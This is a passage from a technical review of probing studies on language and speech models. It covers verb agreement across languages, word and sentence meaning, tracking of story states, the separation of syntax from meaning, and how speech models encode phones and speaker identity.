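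The researchers then took the number direction from the English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model processed Spanish ones. When the subject was singular, this switched the model's average preference to the plural verb. Subtracting the direction when the subject was plural switched the preference to the singular verb. In one example, the plurals "son" and "eran" replaced the singulars "era" and "es" among the model's ten most likely next words, while most of the other words stayed.

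The outcome is the average difference between the scores of the two verb forms, which doesn't measure how many individual sentences switched. The researchers also chose the strength of the change that worked well on a separate set of sentences. In a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the preference for plural subjects but only weakened it for singular ones. English and Spanish are also related, and both mark number on nouns and verbs.

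Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models from five families. Their prompts asked for a verb form directly, in the pattern "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]". They patched one attention head at a time and measured

recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered),

where each term is the score of the right form minus that of the wrong one. If this difference is 3 with the original pronoun, −3 with a different pronoun and 0 after patching, the head recovers (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5 of the preference.

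For each language, this gives a map of which heads matter. The maps were similar across the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, and less similar for the four whose verbs do not. English fell in between, and resembled the first group most in the third person singular, the only case where a regular English verb takes an ending.

In these prompts, the pronoun comes immediately before the verb, so the model never has to find the subject among several nouns, which is the hardest part of agreement. The researchers also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Their result supports a mechanism shared across languages for choosing a verb ending once the subject is known, but it leaves open whether languages also share a way of finding the subject.

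### Agreement in 101 languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of behaviour. It applies BLiMP's minimal-pair method to 101 languages, with 128,321 pairs that test agreement in number, person or gender. To make each pair, a program finds the subject and verb in an annotated sentence and changes the verb to a form that should be wrong.

That step can fail, because languages differ in when they require agreement. In Turkish, a plural subject that comes before the verb takes a singular verb about 84% of the time, so a model that favors the singular is not making a mistake. For each language and type of agreement, the team counted how often verbs matched their subjects. They dropped types whose rate was clearly below 90% and kept the uncertain ones. In 14 of the 101 languages, no type was clearly above 90%, so some of their pairs may be faulty.

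Of the 42 models tested, the largest Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models did best, each averaging 90.2%. They scored about 99% on English and 98% on the most common tenth of the languages, but only 81.1% and 78.3% on the least common 60%.

Size alone does not close this gap. The Goldfish models, which have 125 million parameters and are each trained on one language, averaged 93.8% accuracy on the 70 languages they cover. On the same languages, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters averaged 93.2% and Llama 3 with 70 billion averaged 92.6%. Training a model further as a chatbot lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

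Attractors still made the models less confident in the correct sentence, a decade after Linzen and colleagues' first tests. The distance between subject and verb had no such effect. Even so, *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) points out that the pairs are fairly easy overall, since the small Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages.

### Unusual words and other rules

Gulordava and colleagues' nonsense sentences show that the LSTMs' accuracy depended on the words in the sentence, which it would not if they applied a purely grammatical rule. Jumelet and colleagues found a similar weakness in much larger models. The less predictable a sentence was to one of these models, the less the model favoured the correct verb. The models also did worse when the correct form consisted of more tokens than the wrong one, as often happens with rare words. The closest evidence on invented words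 comes from a different task, dependency probing, where Maudslay and Cotterell found that such words lower probe scores.

Language models may use the same mechanism for agreement with rare and common nouns, even though they are less accurate on rare ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched five models for the connections responsible for agreement, using nouns from different frequency bands. The connections found for rare and common nouns overlapped about as much as those found with two different samples from the same band. Accuracy may be lower on rare nouns because they give the mechanism a weaker signal.

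A model's accuracy on agreement is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest of grammar. In the English BLiMP results that Graichen and colleagues collected, the median accuracy was above 85% for every category of agreement but below 75% for several areas that depend more on meaning, including pronoun reference and words like "any". *BLiMPPI* (2026) tested words like "any" in many languages and compared the scores with those of the same six models on MultiBLiMP. The models averaged 66.7% on BLiMPPI and 86.4% on MultiBLiMP in Icelandic, and 87.5% and 98.6% in Greek, although the Icelandic figure is based on only 47 pairs.

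The interventions may not work for other features either. English number has two values, so researchers can reverse it by moving a vector across a boundary, then check the result by seeing which of two verb forms the model prefers. A feature with many values, such as case in Finnish, has no single opposite, and a choice between two words cannot show a model's whole analysis of phrase structure. Hao and Linzen leave open which other features would respond as clearly as number does. Few researchers have tried to find out, and only 19% of the studies in Graichen and colleagues' review intervened on a model.

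## Word meaning and sentence meaning

Researchers use the word "semantic" for at least four different properties. The first is whether a particular word, such as "bank", occurs in a sentence, which is what the word-content task probes. The second is what a word type means, for instance that a bank is a kind of institution. The third is what a word means in a particular sentence, such as whether "bank" refers to the institution or the side of a river. The fourth is the meaning of a whole sentence. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words in the same senses but describe different events.

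| Property | Example question | Simple cue to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Word content | Does "bank" occur here? | The list of words in the sentence |
| Meaning of the word type | Is a bank a kind of institution? | Which words tend to fill which relation |
| Sense in context | Is this bank beside a river? | The word's most frequent sense |
| Sentence meaning | Who bit whom? | The words without their order, and what usually happens |

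### What a word type means

A transformer computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word at each layer, so it has no single vector for the word's general meaning. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) built one by averaging a word's vectors over its occurrences and over several layers. They did this for the 100,000 most frequent words in English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish, running each word through BERT either alone or in 10 or 100 sentences.

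One of the five tests, run only in English and German, covered lexical relations. A classifier took the vectors of two words and labeled the pair as synonyms, antonyms, a kind and its category ("dog" and "animal"), a part and its whole ("wheel" and "car"), or unrelated. The 10,000 word pairs came from WordNet, with equal numbers in each class.

| Word vectors | English (F1) | German (F1) |
|---|---|---|
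| Random numbers | 0.473 | 0.512 |
| fastText | 0.660 | 0.601 |
| Multilingual BERT, best setting | 0.704 | 0.661 |
| BERT for one language, best setting | 0.722 | 0.682 |

Guessing among five equal classes would score about 0.2, but random vectors score more than twice that. A random vector contains no information about meaning, but each word always has the same one, so the classifier can probably learn which words tend to fill which relation. For example, "animal" is the category in many pairs. If scores are rescaled so that random vectors get 0 and a perfect score is 1, BERT gets 0.47 in English and 0.35 in German, while fastText gets 0.35 and 0.18. Seeing the words in sentences made little difference, as BERT's best English score before rescaling was still 0.718 when it received each word alone.

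Vulić and colleagues also compared layers, using tests that mostly rely on distances between vectors. In one test, they correlated the similarity of word vectors with people's similarity ratings for the same word pairs. In English, the correlation peaked at 0.513 in layer 1 and fell to 0.361 in layer 9. In Finnish, it fell from 0.466 in layer 1 to 0.286 in layer 12. Scores for analogies and word translation also peaked within layers 1 to 5. The team concluded that the lower layers hold most of the information about word types.

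The scores for lexical relations fit this conclusion less well. For English words without context, the classifier scored 0.683 on the top layer alone and 0.688 on an average of the starting vectors and the first two layers. In German, the two scores were 0.628 and 0.649. So a trained classifier can still find most of the information in the top layer, where plain distances between vectors have become a poor guide to meaning.

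### Which sense a word has

Researchers usually label word senses using an inventory, a dictionary-like list of each word's senses. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) used SemCor, a corpus in which annotators marked words with their senses from the WordNet inventory. They averaged BERT's vectors for all occurrences of each sense in the training data, then gave each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest average.

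Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the average vector for "bank" is (4, 1) in the institution sense and (1, 4) in the river sense. A new occurrence has the vector (3, 2). Its squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2 from the first average and 2² + 2² = 8 from the second, so the classifier assigns it the institution sense.

This method reached an F1 score of 71.1. A baseline that always chose a word's most frequent sense, without using the sentence or the model, scored 64.8. BERT's vectors closed only 18% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Annotators do not always agree on fine distinctions, so the highest achievable score must be below 100 and the true share is probably higher. The classifier also used the most frequent sense for any word missing from its training data, so part of its score comes from the baseline.

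Coenen and colleagues then trained a matrix, similar to Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, to bring occurrences of the same word sense closer together, which raised the score to 71.5. A matrix that reduced BERT's 768 dimensions to 128 still reached 71.2, which the team took as a sign that sense information may lie in a smaller subspace. But a random matrix of the same size reached 69.6, since random projections roughly preserve distances. The evidence for a compact sense subspace is therefore the 1.6-point difference between the trained and random matrices.

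Another of their experiments tested how the surrounding text affects a word's vector in BERT. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in two senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". In the final layer, the share of words whose vectors were closer to the average vector for the wrong sense than to the one for the right sense rose from 2.4% to 8.2%. Adding a random sentence instead had no such effect. BERT apparently mixes some of the other sense into the word's vector, although a reader would keep the two senses separate.

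Two newer studies seem to disagree about which layers distinguish word senses most clearly. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* trained linear probes on SemCor senses at each layer of Gemma-12B. Accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then partly recovered. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that an ambiguous word's vectors for different senses were furthest apart in the middle layers of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models.

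The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The Gemma probe chose among the 1,000 most frequent senses across all words. If only one sense of a word is on that list, a probe can identify the sense from the word alone. The same study found that probes for word identity also do worst around the middle layers. Word identity doesn't help when the task is to compare two uses of the same word.

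Scott and colleagues also found that the vectors for different senses became more similar again in the late layers, where the model's next-word predictions diverged most. Activation patching showed that the small remaining differences determined the output. A researcher who measured only the similarity of late vectors would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the distinction.

The confusion between a word and its sense also affects sparse autoencoders. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, 18% to 32% of the active components in each layer did not distinguish between senses of the same word. An autoencoder with four times as many components gave nearly the same result.

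### Odd words and reversed clauses

Most of the tasks that Conneau and colleagues called semantic concern tense and number, but two come closer to testing what a sentence means. In the odd-word task, the team replaced one noun or verb in half of the sentences with another word of the same class. For example, "real or a ploy" became "real or a spoonful". The probe must decide whether a sentence is intact. To stop it from relying on rare word pairs, the team chose replacements that formed bigrams about as frequent as the original ones.

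The clause-inversion task uses sentences made of two joined clauses, with the clauses swapped in half of them. For example, "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one" became "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories". The result is grammatical, but "each one" and "they" both come before the memories they refer to.

| Accuracy (%) | Odd word | Clause inversion |
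|---|---|---|
| Word-bigram statistics | 39.9 | 55.7 |
| Averaged word vectors | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| BiLSTM-last, untrained | 51.1 | 64.3 |
| BiLSTM-last, translation into French | 52.0 | 71.2 |
| BiLSTM-max, untrained | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| BiLSTM-max, translation into French | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| BiLSTM-max, translation into German | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| People | 81.2 | 85.0 |

On the odd-word task, a classifier using bigram statistics did worse than guessing, probably because no replacement word occurred in both the training and the test data. A word that marked altered sentences in training would then appear in the test data only as an original word, so the classifier would be systematically wrong about it.

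The untrained BiLSTM-max encoder reached 73.3%, as good as the encoders trained on translation and less than 8 points below people. Scores also stayed almost flat throughout training, so the 73.2% reached with translation training is not good evidence that translation teaches an encoder which words make sense together.

Conneau and colleagues could not fully explain this result. Random recurrent weights crudely encode word positions, but the odd word can be anywhere in the sentence, so position alone should not help. Pooling seems to matter, since every BiLSTM-last encoder scored below 56%. Six of the seven trained BiLSTM-max encoders scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, about the same as the untrained one, so their probes may have relied on a cue available without training. The seventh, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 62.1%.

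People do not seem to use this cue, whatever it is. In a preliminary comparison, they judged 62% of the sentences to be intact, when 48% really were. The probe on the untrained encoder labelled 83% as altered and rejected many ordinary sentences for no visible reason. It also rejected "I didn't come here to reunite you", which had been altered (the original word was "undermine") but which people reasonably accepted. At least 31% of the sentences must have been intact ones that the probe labelled as altered, so its accuracy in this comparison was at most 69%, slightly below the 73.3% on the full test set. Despite this mismatch, the kinds of error differ greatly, because the probe tended to reject intact sentences while people tended to accept altered ones.

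The clause inversion task gives better evidence of learning. Training on translation into German raised BiLSTM-max's accuracy from 68.3% to 76.2%, closing 47% of the gap between the untrained encoder and human accuracy. Some of that gain may come from detecting cues such as a pronoun that appears before its noun, rather than from capturing how the two events relate.

### Edge probing

A probe on a whole-sentence vector cannot show where in the sentence its evidence came from. Tenney, Xia and colleagues introduced edge probing to address this in *What do you learn from context?* (2019). The researcher marks one or two spans of words, and the probe receives only the model's vectors for those spans. It pools each span into one vector, joins the vectors if there are two spans, and predicts a label with a small neural network.

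In "Mary pushed John", with "pushed" and "Mary" as the marked spans, the probe must label Mary as the one who pushes. It never receives the vector for "John", so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary".

The team trained the same probe on context-free word vectors, which sets a floor for what the marked words reveal by themselves. The tasks they counted as more semantic were:

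- semantic roles, divided into core roles (who pushes and who is pushed) and other roles, such as purpose or cause
- proto-roles, which are finer properties of a participant, such as whether it is aware of the event or changes state
- coreference, meaning whether two expressions refer to the same thing
- relations, such as cause and effect, between two things in a sentence

The next table gives F1 scores for the large version of BERT, with dependency labels for comparison. Word vectors alone fall short of a perfect score, and the last column gives the share of that shortfall that context removed.

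| Task | Word vectors | BERT-large | Points added | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 | 0.77 |
| Core roles | 76.3 | 94.6 | 18.3 | 0.77 |
| Other roles | 76.9 | 86.9 | 10.0 | 0.43 |
| Coreference, ordinary text | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 | 0.65 |
| Coreference, difficult pronouns | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 | 0.18 |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 | 0.30 |
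| Proto-roles, second dataset | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| Relations | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 | 0.60 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context mainly improves the representation of syntax and adds less for meaning. This fits ELMo well, since context added 13.6 points for dependency labels, 8.7 for coreference in ordinary text and only 1.0 to 4.7 for proto-roles. It fits BERT-large less well, because context improved coreference in ordinary text about as much as dependencies.

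ELMo's large gain on relations is weaker evidence of understanding than its size suggests, because a word such as "caused" between the two marked spans often indicates the relation. Adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to the word-vector probe produced more than 70% of ELMo's gain.

Core roles are closely tied to grammar, since the one who acts is usually the subject. A simple network that combined each word with two neighbours on each side achieved 80% to 90% of the full ELMo model's performance on core roles, dependencies and parts of speech. It fell further behind on coreference, proto-roles and non-core roles, so ELMo's gains on those tasks depended more on distant words.

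Grammar alone does not settle what the difficult pronouns refer to, as in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy". On these sentences, ELMo scored slightly below its own word vectors. BERT-large gained 8.4 points, but its score is uncertain by about 6 points, and separate runs varied from the mid-50s to the high 60s.

Roles are easier to guess in natural text than in sentences generally. Denning and colleagues point out that common sense is enough to tell who acted in "the ball was kicked by the boy". Roles can also be guessed in "the dog bit the man", because dogs bite people more often than people bite dogs. To avoid this problem, Denning and colleagues tested reversible events, such as a tiger punching a panther, where only grammar shows who did what. They found little sign of roles in sentence vectors. High edge-probing scores on core roles may thus partly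 reflect how predictable ordinary events are.

### The state of things in a story

The probes described so far label words or the relations between them. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) labels the situation that a text describes. For example, if a chest contains only a key and someone picks up the key, the chest is then empty, even though no sentence states this.

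"Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models" (Li et al., 2021) studied BART and T5, two transformers that encode a text and then generate a continuation. One dataset, Alchemy, lists the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The other, TextWorld, consists of text games with rooms, containers and objects. The researchers fine-tuned the models to continue these texts, froze them, and trained a linear probe to label statements about each object as true or false. In TextWorld, the label could also be "unknown", because the player might not have explored every room.

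In Alchemy, the probe received only the vectors for a beaker's opening description and had to predict what the beaker contained after the last instruction. If the first beaker starts with 2 green and a later instruction drains it, the right answer is "empty", even though the probed words are "the first beaker has 2 green". The encoder can include the later change in these vectors because it uses the words on both sides of each token.

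| Correct (%) | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, all beakers | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Commonest final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

For single beakers, T5 closed about a third of the gap between assuming no change and a perfect score. The probe rarely recovered the whole state, because one wrong beaker makes the state wrong. Pretraining on ordinary text mattered more than fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, T5 reached 74.1% on single beakers, while the best model trained only on Alchemy reached 62.8%, no better than assuming no change.

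Li and colleagues then tested whether the models use this information. They encoded one text in which an instruction empties the first beaker and another in which an instruction empties the second, then copied the second beaker's vectors from the second text into the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but if the model used these vectors to represent the beakers, it should now treat both as empty. The share of generated instructions consistent with two empty beakers rose from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART.

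This is strong evidence that the models use the represented state, though only in a very simple world. The paper leaves open whether mistakes in the generated text come from mistakes in that state, and whether the result would hold in richer situations.

Decoders seem to solve a similar task differently. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about objects in seven boxes. Each text included several instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and ended with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the". If a model keeps a running record of where the objects are, the vector at the last word should encode the location of every object.

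In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of each mentioned object stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box named at the end reached nearly 90%, where chance was 50%. The model apparently gathers information about a box only when the text names it at the end. The researchers also looked for that box's previous states in earlier layers and did not find them, so the model does not seem to replay the instructions one by one.

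The two studies are compatible because a decoder's vector for an early mention of a box cannot reflect later instructions, whereas BART and T5's vectors for the opening description can. Li and colleagues had also fine-tuned their models on the task. The location probes' failure is therefore evidence that a decoder does not hold a complete record at that position, and the high score for the named box shows that the model still has the information it needs for that box.

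Tang and colleagues also found that an instruction to remove an object adds a signal that makes the object's name less likely, whichever box the text asks about. They used this to predict errors, which they then found in the models' answers. A probe that only checked whether the right object was decodable would not have revealed this shortcut.

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) addresses the question of place by reconstructing the state after every sentence of a story. It distinguishes between information a decoder can recover from one hidden vector and information it can recover only by combining several sentences. This distinction matters because a powerful probe given the whole story could itself work out the state.

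### Separating grammar from meaning

If a model stores grammar and meaning in different parts of its vectors, researchers should be able to remove one and keep the other. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) tests this on DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model.

The researchers collected about 2,000 English sentences of up to 10 words. For grammar, they matched each sentence with others that had the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" has the same sequence as "You could neatly arrange the items". For meaning, they used an English paraphrase ("The rules must be followed with care") and translations into six languages.

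Averaging the vectors of sentences with the same sequence should keep what they share and blur their different meanings. The team called this average the syntax centroid. The average over the six translations is the semantic centroid. To remove either centroid c from a sentence vector x, they computed

x′ = x − ((x · c) / (c · c)) c,

which deletes the part of x that points along c. If x = (3, 4) and c = (2, 0), then x · c = 6 and c · c = 4. The formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4).

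Two probes measured the effect. One was a linear classifier that predicted the part-of-speech sequence. The other searched all the paraphrases for the most similar vectors and succeeded if the correct paraphrase was among the top three. Each figure below comes from the model's best layer.

| Removed from the sentence vector | Part-of-speech sequence named | Right paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
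| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Its syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| A syntax centroid for another sequence | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The two kinds of information separate well on these tests. Removing the syntax centroid nearly eliminated the first probe's accuracy and slightly improved the search for paraphrases. Removing the semantic centroid left the first probe unchanged and made the search worse, though it still succeeded in two thirds of cases.

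Acevedo and colleagues also compared the vectors directly, by checking whether matched sentences had the same neighbours. Sentences with the same grammar were similar at every layer. Paraphrases were dissimilar in the early layers and most similar in the middle ones, which partly supports the older claim that models process grammar before meaning. On this measure, removing the syntax centroid also reduced the similarity of paraphrases, so they concluded that grammar is easier to isolate than meaning. The results of the paraphrase search suggest the opposite, so the asymmetry may depend on the measure.

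Earlier and later studies of smaller models also found a separation between grammar and meaning. Coenen and colleagues reported that, in BERT, the directions of their word-sense probe were nearly perpendicular to those of the structural probe. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) learned separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in Pythia models. It tested each subspace on retrieving sentences with the same structure or the same meaning, and found strong evidence that the models represent the two separately.

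These results depend on how one defines grammar and meaning. Two sentences can have the same sequence of parts of speech but different structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", "with a spoon" describes the eating, while in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" describes the twist. The semantic centroid contains whatever six translations share, including the topic and the things mentioned. A model could score well on the paraphrase search from these alone, since few other sentences in the set concern rules and care. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" share a part-of-speech sequence and a topic, so neither test requires telling them apart. Together, the two centroids account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the middle layers. The team did not test how removing them affects the text the model generates.

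### When a probe for meaning fails

Researchers agree on how to label sentence length, but they have no agreed way to choose labels for meaning. WordNet lists senses for each word, but another dictionary may divide the same uses more finely or more coarsely. *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) describes two alternatives to such lists. Researchers can use pairs of sentences that contrast two uses of a word, or let another word in the text determine its meaning.

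Some differences in meaning may be matters of degree rather than separate classes. When Coenen and colleagues plotted BERT's vectors for "die", they saw clear clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, the vectors were also roughly ordered by how many people had died. A sense inventory has no labels for this ordering, so a probe trained on its labels would not test for it.

Semantic roles can be defined in different ways. One scheme labels Mary in "Mary pushed John" as the agent, while proto-roles describe her by a set of properties, such as being aware of the event. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) compared role schemes on multilingual BERT and found that the choice of scheme substantially changed the probing results.

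A low score for a semantic property is therefore weak evidence that a model does not represent that meaning. The model may divide meanings differently from the annotators, just as it may divide sentences differently from a theory of syntax. Testing a second set of labels can reveal this, but if the model scores low on both, the cause may still be an assumption the two sets share. Testing the model's behaviour avoids some of this problem. For example, if a model continues "she sat on the bank" in the same way whether the story is set by a river or in a city, that failure does not depend on how a dictionary divides the word's senses.

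## Speech sounds and speaker identity

A recording of a sentence captures the speaker's pitch, accent and mood as well as the words, along with traces of the room and the microphone. Models that take audio as input may therefore represent properties that are absent from a text model's input, and researchers probe for them with the same methods they use on text models.

### How a model turns sound into vectors

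A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, usually 16,000 per second for speech. A speech model divides this list into short stretches called frames and computes one vector per frame at each layer. In wav2vec 2.0, a widely studied model from 2020, convolutional layers turn the waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds, so three seconds of speech (48,000 measurements) become about 150 frames. The model's 12 or 24 transformer layers then add information from the rest of the recording to each vector.

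wav2vec 2.0 is self-supervised, meaning that it learns from audio without transcripts. Training hides parts of each recording, and the model has to pick the true hidden segment out of a set of distractors. HuBERT and WavLM, two related models, instead predict which cluster of similar sounds a hidden frame belongs to.

A phone is a single speech sound as someone produces it. A phoneme is a class of phones that speakers of a language treat as the same sound. English speakers release a puff of air after the "t" in "top" but not after the one in "stop". These are two phones, but English speakers treat them as the same sound, so they belong to one phoneme. In Thai they are two phonemes, and swapping them can turn one word into another. Probing studies often use "phone" and "phoneme" interchangeably.

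Most phone labels come from forced alignment, in which a program looks up a transcript's words in a pronunciation dictionary and estimates when each predicted sound starts and ends in the recording. The labels may therefore differ from the sounds that a speaker with a strong accent produces.

### What is said, how, and by whom

In 1967, the phonetician David Abercrombie divided the sound of speech into three strands that are always present together. The University of Stuttgart's introduction to voice quality lists them as segmental features (consonants and vowels), voice quality (such as creaky or breathy voice) and voice dynamics (such as pitch and loudness). They roughly match what someone says, who is speaking and how they say it.

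The match is only rough because languages use the strands differently. A breathy voice may be a speaker's habit in English, but in Gujarati it distinguishes one vowel from another. Phoneticians therefore also sort features by what they convey and how long they last. Linguistic features are brief and distinguish words, paralinguistic features convey attitude or emotion over a longer stretch, and extralinguistic features last as long as the speaker's voice does.

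| Property | Question it answers | How long it lasts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | What is said? | A fraction of a second | Distribution of energy across frequencies |
| Tone of voice | How is it said? | A phrase or longer | Pitch, loudness, tempo, voice quality |
| Accent | Who says it, judging by pronunciation? | Years | Phones, stress and rhythm |
| Sex | Who says it? | Mostly lifelong | Pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract |
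| Identity | Who says it? | Mostly lifelong | All of the above |

Accent is the hardest property to classify because it is a fact about the speaker, but a listener can detect it only from how the speaker pronounces words.

### Known speakers and new ones

Reynolds (1995), in *Automatic Speaker Recognition Using Gaussian Mixture Speaker Models*, distinguishes identification, which is finding the voice in a known group that best matches a recording, from verification, which is determining whether a speaker is who they claim to be.

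A probe for speaker identity usually performs closed-set identification. It trains on some recordings of each person, is tested on others, and must choose a name from the same list. It cannot say that a voice is new. A verification system instead compares the vectors a and b of two recordings and accepts them as the same speaker if

similarity(a, b) > t,

where t is a threshold set in advance. This works for people who were not in the training data, because the system needs only a useful measure of similarity.

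A high identification score does not guarantee good verification. A probe choosing among 40 known speakers can use any feature that separates them, even one that many other people share. *TS-SP* (2026) notes that audio language models, which take in sound and produce text, do poorly at verification without training for it.

### Pitch, microphones and other stand-ins for identity

Identifying speakers from clean recordings does not require a neural network. Reynolds (1994) used a simple statistical model of each person's speech to identify 168 speakers from TIMIT, a corpus of read English sentences, with 99.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 76.2% on the same corpus sent through telephone lines. In *The effects of telephone transmission degradations on speaker recognition performance* (1995), a similar system tested on all 630 TIMIT speakers was 99.5% accurate on clean speech and 60.7% accurate on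 telephone speech.

Acoustic measurements identify speakers in clean TIMIT recordings with about 99.5% accuracy. The baseline for a probe on these recordings is therefore about 99.5%, even though chance is well below 1%, and a perfect probe would improve on it by only half a percentage point.

Pitch alone accounts for much of the baseline accuracy in predicting a speaker's sex and part of it in identifying the speaker. The review *Individual variation in suprasegmental perception* describes an early study in which human listeners also identified speakers from prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) alone, and pitch was an especially useful cue.

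Recording conditions are a less obvious cue to a speaker's identity. If each person records in their own room with their own microphone, a probe can identify speakers by their equipment and appear to have learned their voices. Several studies have found information about recording conditions in speaker embeddings, the vectors a network produces to identify speakers. *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (2019) identified the recording session out of 848 with about 45% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Most errors were confusions with another session by the same speaker. *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025) predicted which of six handsets had made a recording with accuracy well above the 16.7% expected by chance.

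Removing cues about recording conditions from speaker embeddings is difficult. *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations* (2020) tested embeddings designed to encode only the speaker's identity. These embeddings contained less information about the microphone and the type of noise than ordinary embeddings did, but still revealed the room. In *Channel adversarial training for speaker verification and diarization* (2019), Luu, Bell and Renals trained a second network to detect whether two embeddings of one speaker came from the same recording, and penalised the embeddings when that network succeeded. Verification errors fell by 4% relative to a strong baseline.

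*Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) cites a finding that the vectors for silent stretches contain more speaker information than those for speech. A transformer may store facts about the whole recording in these frames because they have no phones to represent. But silence also exposes background noise, which identifies the room, so some of the apparent speaker information may come from the recording conditions. Recording each speaker in several rooms and with several microphones could separate the two explanations.

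A model can use speaker identity to predict another property, such as accent. Yang, Shekar and colleagues (2023), in *What Can an Accent Identifier Learn?*, trained wav2vec 2.0 to recognise seven accents of English from 28 speakers, four per accent. Their first version was highly accurate on the training speakers but did very badly on new ones, because it had learned to identify each speaker and match that person to an accent. The team then randomly altered the pitch and resonances of the training recordings, which changes the voice but largely preserves the accent. The final model reached 75.9% accuracy on seven unseen speakers, one per accent, compared with 14.3% by chance. Seven people are too few to say much about accents in general.

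### Which layers contain phones and speakers

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, gave the standard early account of wav2vec 2.0. They used measures that don't require a trained classifier. For phones, they averaged the model's vectors over the middle third of each sound, grouped the averages into 500 clusters, and calculated how much information a sound's cluster gives about its phone label. For properties represented as vectors, such as a word's GloVe embedding, they measured the correlation between those vectors and the model's own.

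The early layers most resembled a spectrogram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time. In the 12-layer model, phone information peaked around layers 6 and 7. In the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of audio, it peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19. Word identity was clearest in layers 12 to 18, and word meaning in layers 14 to 16. Deeper layers became more like the input again, which makes sense for a model trained to recognise a hidden stretch of sound.

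Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) measured speaker identity, which Pasad and colleagues did not, in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*. They tested 11 models, using 1,327 speakers. They averaged the frame vectors of each recording and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 500 units. They divided pitch and tempo each into high, normal and low. The table gives validation accuracy at the best layer, with the layer number in brackets. The last row is a network trained only to recognise speakers.

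| Model | Speaker (%) | Sex (%) | Pitch (%) | Tempo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 12 layers | 84.3 (3) | 99.1 (3) | 93.2 (1) | 85.3 (8) |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, 24 layers | 96.0 (19) | 99.4 (19) | 94.1 (1) | 86.4 (15) |
| WavLM Large, 24 layers | 98.7 (3) | 99.4 (4) | 93.6 (3) | 86.8 (20) |
| HuBERT XLarge, 48 layers | 95.6 (6) | 99.2 (7) | 92.8 (3) | 87.7 (48) |
| ResNet-34, speaker recognition | 98.4 | 99.5 | 86.3 | 68.4 |

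Pitch is easiest to predict from the first few layers of every model, and tempo from much later layers. The best layer for speaker identity varies more and is usually early, but in wav2vec 2.0 Large it is layer 19. Several other large models lose speaker information in the middle layers and regain it near the end. It is therefore too simple to say, as is common, that early layers contain the voice and late layers contain the words.

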